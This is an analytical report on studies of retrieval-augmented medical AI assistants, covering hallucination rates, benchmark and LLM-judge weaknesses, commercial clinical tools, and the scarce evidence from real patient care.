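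The search had a perfect score for context recall, so the passages contained everything the reference answers needed. The omissions therefore occurred when the models wrote their answers. The perfect recall also means the study did not test incomplete evidence, and its results are closer to a best case than to an estimate for ordinary use. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that real questions often need several guidelines, whereas each of theirs needed only one.

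In the study, retrieval raised O4-Mini's faithfulness from 34.8% to 99.5%. A model answering without the guideline text can give a correct answer that the text doesn't support, so the 34.8% figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of its claims were false. The clinicians rated only answers written with retrieval, so their ratings can't show how much retrieval improved accuracy or safety.

### Fewer hallucinations about mouth cancer

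In a fairer comparison by Vollmer and colleagues, five models answered 50 questions about Germany's national guideline on mouth cancer, with and without five passages from it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer without being told which answers had used retrieval. It flagged an answer as a hallucination if any claim contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or contained invented specifics.

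| Model | Hallucination without retrieval | With retrieval | Change in accuracy (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | +0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | +0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | +0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | +0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | +0.36 |
| Average | 42% | 4% | +0.64 |

Retrieval improved accuracy most in the three weaker models, and the gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek could be due to chance. Hallucinations fell sharply in all five models. Retrieval also shortened the average answer from 484 to 264 words, and shorter answers have fewer opportunities for false claims, but the drop in hallucinations remained large after the researchers adjusted for length.

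The size of the effect depends on what counts as a hallucination. In an earlier round, surgeons found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, compared with the judge's 36%. In the later round, the surgeons' overall rate was 16.5%, close to the judge's 18.2%, so they had evidently become stricter. The judge may also have flagged answers that followed newer or foreign advice, because the reference answers came from the same 2021 guideline that the system searched.

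The surgeons' opinion of retrieval could also have influenced their ratings. Vollmer and colleagues removed all citations from the answers, but when asked to guess which answers had used the guideline, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time. Few studies test whether raters can guess this, and the result casts doubt on other evaluations that describe their raters as blinded.

As in the NICE study, the search rarely failed. It returned 92% of the reference sections in its top five passages. When the researchers gave DeepSeek exactly the right section, its hallucination rate fell to zero. The benchmark is good evidence that models make fewer false claims about a guideline when they can read the relevant part, but it doesn't show what they do when that part is missing.

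### No gain for midwives in Zanzibar

Ren found no such benefit for MAM-AI, the offline assistant for nurse-midwives. On HealthBench, retrieval barely changed a small model's score but lowered a larger model's by 0.10. That is a substantial loss, because the best models of about that size scored only 0.26 to 0.27 without retrieval.

A second test used 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. The small model that MAM-AI uses covered 32.8% of the key facts without retrieval and 27.9% with it. In an earlier version of the system, a new embedding model raised the share of relevant passages for these cases from 27% to 40%, but coverage of the key facts stayed at about 12.5%.

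Individual answers could still depend heavily on the passages retrieved. Ren described one pregnant patient in two ways, as having "severe nausea" and as having "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe sickness in pregnancy. For the first description, the search found a section on treatment, and the assistant named three anti-sickness drugs and listed the tests she needed. For the second, the search found a definition, a study exercise for students and a general passage on treatment, and the assistant said only that the patient would get "an antiemetic", without naming one. The second answer was less useful even though the description was more precise and the library contained the right section.

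Ren keeps retrieval in MAM-AI for safety, traceability and local detail. Traceability is a good reason, because a midwife can open the cited page and check a dose. Local detail is also a sensible reason, since a small model is unlikely to have learned Zanzibar's own protocols. The safety argument has less support. Ren argues that a model that stays close to its sources is less likely to invent things, but the judge rated about 16% of the answers to the Kenyan cases as harmful whether or not the model used retrieval.

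### Facts the model has never seen

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) offer an explanation for results like these in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. They used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. In their main method, a language model writes a query, the database returns the matching facts, and the answering model receives them as evidence.

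| Questions | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| US medical exam questions | 71–93% | 73–92% |
| Well-known links between diseases and drugs | 100% | 100% |
| Invented drugs and diseases | 21–23% | 99–100% |

The ranges cover four models, from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5.2. On exam questions, no model's score changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. On questions about the invented facts, the models were guessing among four options until they had the answer from the graph.

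The last row shows what retrieval can do under ideal conditions, because the graph always contained the answer and every query found something. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company that makes the database they tested, so their favourable results call for more caution than their finding that it didn't help with exam questions.

They also asked about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training. Without retrieval, the models matched drugs to diseases correctly about 84% of the time, apparently because drug names contain clues about their class. The models nearly always failed on pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, because its name doesn't indicate the disease. A model can guess a new drug's use from its name without knowing its dose limits or whether it is safe for people with kidney disease, and retrieval could still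 be essential for those questions. A model that reasons from the drug's class may also attribute the results of an older drug in that class to the new one.

### Why retrieval helps in some tests and hurts in others

Model strength accounts for part of the difference, because stronger models know more and retrieval has less to add. But GPT-5 made far fewer false claims when it had the German guideline, while a much smaller model scored 0.10 lower on HealthBench with retrieval. The type of question and the quality of the passages must matter too.

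A simple model combines these factors. Let *u* be the chance that the language model doesn't know a fact that decides the answer, and *r* the chance that retrieval then corrects the answer. Let *d* be the chance that retrieved text spoils an answer the model would otherwise have got right. Retrieval changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = u\,r - (1-u)\,d$$

Suppose a question is about one guideline's exact recommendation, and the search is good. If *u* = 0.5, *r* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.05, accuracy rises by about 43 percentage points. For a common medical question with mediocre passages, *u* might be 0.1, *r* 0.3 and *d* 0.1, and accuracy would fall by 6 points. These values are illustrative, but the measured results follow the same pattern.

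| Test | Could the model know the answer already? | How good was the evidence? | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, invented facts | No | Nearly perfect | Very large gain |
| Vollmer and colleagues, German guideline | Partly | 92% of reference sections found | Far fewer hallucinations |
| Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, exam questions | Usually | Often correct but redundant | No clear change |
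| Ren, Kenyan cases | Partly | Average relevance 2.1 out of 6 | Small loss |
| Kim and colleagues, patients' questions and exam cases | Often | 22% of passages relevant | Small loss |

The formula also accounts for the larger loss in Ren's bigger model, which has a lower *u*. But a better model may also be harder to distract, which would lower *d*. That might be why the newer and more varied models in the radiology study gained slightly from ordinary retrieval.

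For the woman with the headache, retrieval therefore has little to add to a strong model's answer, and a self-care list that omits the warning could make that answer worse. An assistant could in principle use retrieval only when it is likely to help, but the search's own scores do not reliably identify those cases. In a test of 300 questions with another small model, Ren found that the scores were no better than chance at predicting whether retrieval would improve an answer.

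### Most studies never leave the computer

A 2026 review by Zhao and colleagues found few studies that tested these assistants in patient care. Of the 157 studies of health-care RAG systems it covered, 140 tested the systems only offline, on stored questions or cases. Seventeen included a pilot with users or a realistic workflow, two included a prospective clinical study, and three covered a system in everyday use.

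Of the 45 studies with a formal measure of safety, 22 used a general rating for safety, harm or clinical risk as their main measure. Ten focused on specific clinical dangers, such as contraindicated drugs or a failure to recognise urgency. Those ten, about 6% of the 157 studies in the literature, are the most relevant to a missing qualifier. Only nine of the 157 tested how a system handles contradictory evidence.

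Patients receive less attention than clinicians. Only 27 of the studies covered education for patients or caregivers, and the outcome measured is sometimes how much people like the answers. For example, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, reviewed 11 studies, one of which tested a retrieval system with 20 caregivers. The caregivers rated its usability at 83.8, compared with 72.5 for ordinary ChatGPT, and found it more informative. Such ratings are useful, but caregivers can't mark an answer down for omitting a warning they don't know about. Only two of the 11 studies counted hallucinations, and none tested a model in clinical use.

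### Exam questions, automated judges and small samples

Exam questions mostly test established medicine, which strong models have already learned, so they may understate how much retrieval helps with a hospital's own protocol. They also contain every detail needed for the answer, and usually a list of options, so they don't test whether a model can identify missing information, such as a pregnancy the patient forgot to mention. A high exam score is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will answer real patients' questions safely.

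A model with better benchmark scores can still be unsafe. Ren compared two small models, Gemma 4 and Gemma 3n, using the same retrieved passages and prompt.

| | Gemma 4 | Gemma 3n |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench score | 0.038 | 0.110 |
| Key facts covered in the Kenyan cases | 27.9% | 35.1% |
| Potentially harmful answers | 15.7% | 31.4% |
| Answers flagged as dangerous, out of 312 | 1 | 11 |

By the first two measures, Gemma 3n is clearly better. But it also recommended ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, an antibiotic that can cause brain damage in such babies. Ren chose Gemma 4 for MAM-AI, which seems right for midwives with little supervision. A second language model classified about 10 of Gemma 3n's 11 flagged answers as dangerous and Gemma 4's only flagged answer as a false alarm. No clinician has reviewed these answers.

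Zhao and colleagues found that 41 of the 157 studies used language models as judges, but only 15 of them reported any safeguard against bias. Ren's tests show why safeguards matter. Ren compared five candidate judges with doctors on whether answers met HealthBench criteria. The judge that Ren chose agreed with the doctors 81.6% of the time. A program that always answered "met" would have agreed 85.2% of the time, because the doctors labelled most criteria as met.

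The chosen judge recognised only 68% of the criteria that doctors had marked as unmet, so it could overlook a missing warning that a criterion required. A judge that works for one measure may not work for another. When Ren used the same judge to detect hallucinations, it failed the validation test because it counted refusals and omissions as hallucinations.

The layout of a document can also mislead a judge. In the NICE study, one rule about thyroid tests applied to both adults and children, but the judge misread the indentation as limiting the rule to children and marked a correct answer as unfaithful.

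Human experts avoid some of these problems, but they can review far fewer answers. If one answer in 100 is dangerous, the chance that a sample of 70 contains none is

$$0.99^{70} \approx 0.49$$

A system that would give dangerous advice to 100 out of 10,000 people has about an even chance of giving none in a test of 70 answers. The odds are similar for the 59 reviewed answers in Jha and colleagues' study. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a team would need to check about 3,000 answers to the kind of questions that users ask and find no dangerous ones.

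Experts also disagree with one another, as the two radiologists did about which errors were high-risk. Only 26 of the review's 94 studies with human raters reported how well the raters agreed.

### Products that doctors already use

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are commercial assistants that search medical sources to answer doctors' questions. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Vishwanath and colleagues compared them with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tested older models.

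The general models outscored the clinical products on all three tests. On US exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, while the clinical products OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, the general models scored 77–88% and the clinical products 61–63%. On the third test, which used real questions from doctors, the clinical products did about as well as Google's AI search summaries, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

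JMIR, a digital health journal, reported that OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and "irredeemable methodological flaws". Peer reviewers had worried that general models may have seen the benchmark answers during training. A panel of three AI models also judged the answers. One reviewer wrote that the first version of the paper had "fundamental flaws" in its design, evaluation and conclusions (the journal's *Peer Review File*, 2026). The researchers revised the paper before publication.

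GPT-5.2's published HealthBench score of 88% almost certainly comes from Consensus, a smaller part of the benchmark. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tried to reproduce the score and got 90.9% on Consensus but 46.5% on the full benchmark, where even the answers supplied as ideal scored only about 47%. Consensus has only positive criteria, whereas the full benchmark also deducts points for harmful or unwanted content, so the 88% is weaker evidence of safety than it appears to be.

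Even with these problems, the study gives good reason to doubt that a clinical label or a medical search engine makes a product safer. It can't show whether retrieval caused the lower scores, because the products may also differ from the general models in their underlying model and instructions. Finding out would require comparing the same product with its search on and off and inspecting the passages it retrieves, which outsiders usually can't do.

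These products are also gaining access to medical records. On 3 December 2026, OpenEvidence announced a version that draws on the patient's chart and the institution's protocols as well as the literature, and offered it free to any US practice. Seugling (*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, 2026) notes that the announcement included no data on accuracy or outcomes. Access to the chart could supply a missing pregnancy or kidney test result. But the assistant can also miss something when it searches the chart, and a doctor may assume that it has read the whole chart.

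### Evidence from real care

The most encouraging evidence from practice comes from Kenya, where OpenAI and the health-care provider Penda Health tested an assistant for clinicians over more than 39,000 patient visits. The assistant received details of the consultation and summaries of relevant guidelines. Lewis and colleagues report that clinicians with access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

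The study measured errors in real care, which is a much closer measure of patient safety than a benchmark score. It doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because it compared care with and without the assistant. A clinician could also reject bad advice. The result supports giving trained staff an assistant with good guideline summaries, but it doesn't apply to a patient who asks a chatbot at home.

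The Safe Delivery App is a simpler tool that offers a useful comparison. It gives birth attendants fixed text and videos offline, with no language model. Ren reports that it more than doubled their skills in managing heavy bleeding after birth in a randomised trial in Ethiopia. MAM-AI can answer questions that a fixed library doesn't cover, but it has no comparable trial. Ren had planned a field study in Zanzibar, but a funding delay prevented it.

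Patients' use of these assistants has grown much faster than the evidence on their safety. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice every week, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). OpenAI added that space in July 2026. The test in which ChatGPT Health underrated many emergencies used written cases, so it can't show how many real patients delayed care or sought help sooner because of the advice.

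Incident reports are unlikely to fill this gap, because patients rarely know what an answer left out. A woman who rests with a severe headache and later has a seizure may never connect the two. A charity and a newspaper exposed the problem with Google's summaries of liver blood tests by checking the answers themselves.

Official rules can also leave the checking to clinicians. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, updated its guidance on annual wellness visits in November 2026. According to Seugling, AI may now collect a patient's history from the record, reconcile medication lists and draft a prevention plan, but only if a clinician reviews the results of each task. A reviewer can catch a wrong entry on a medication list, but would have to go back to the record or ask the patient to find a missing one.
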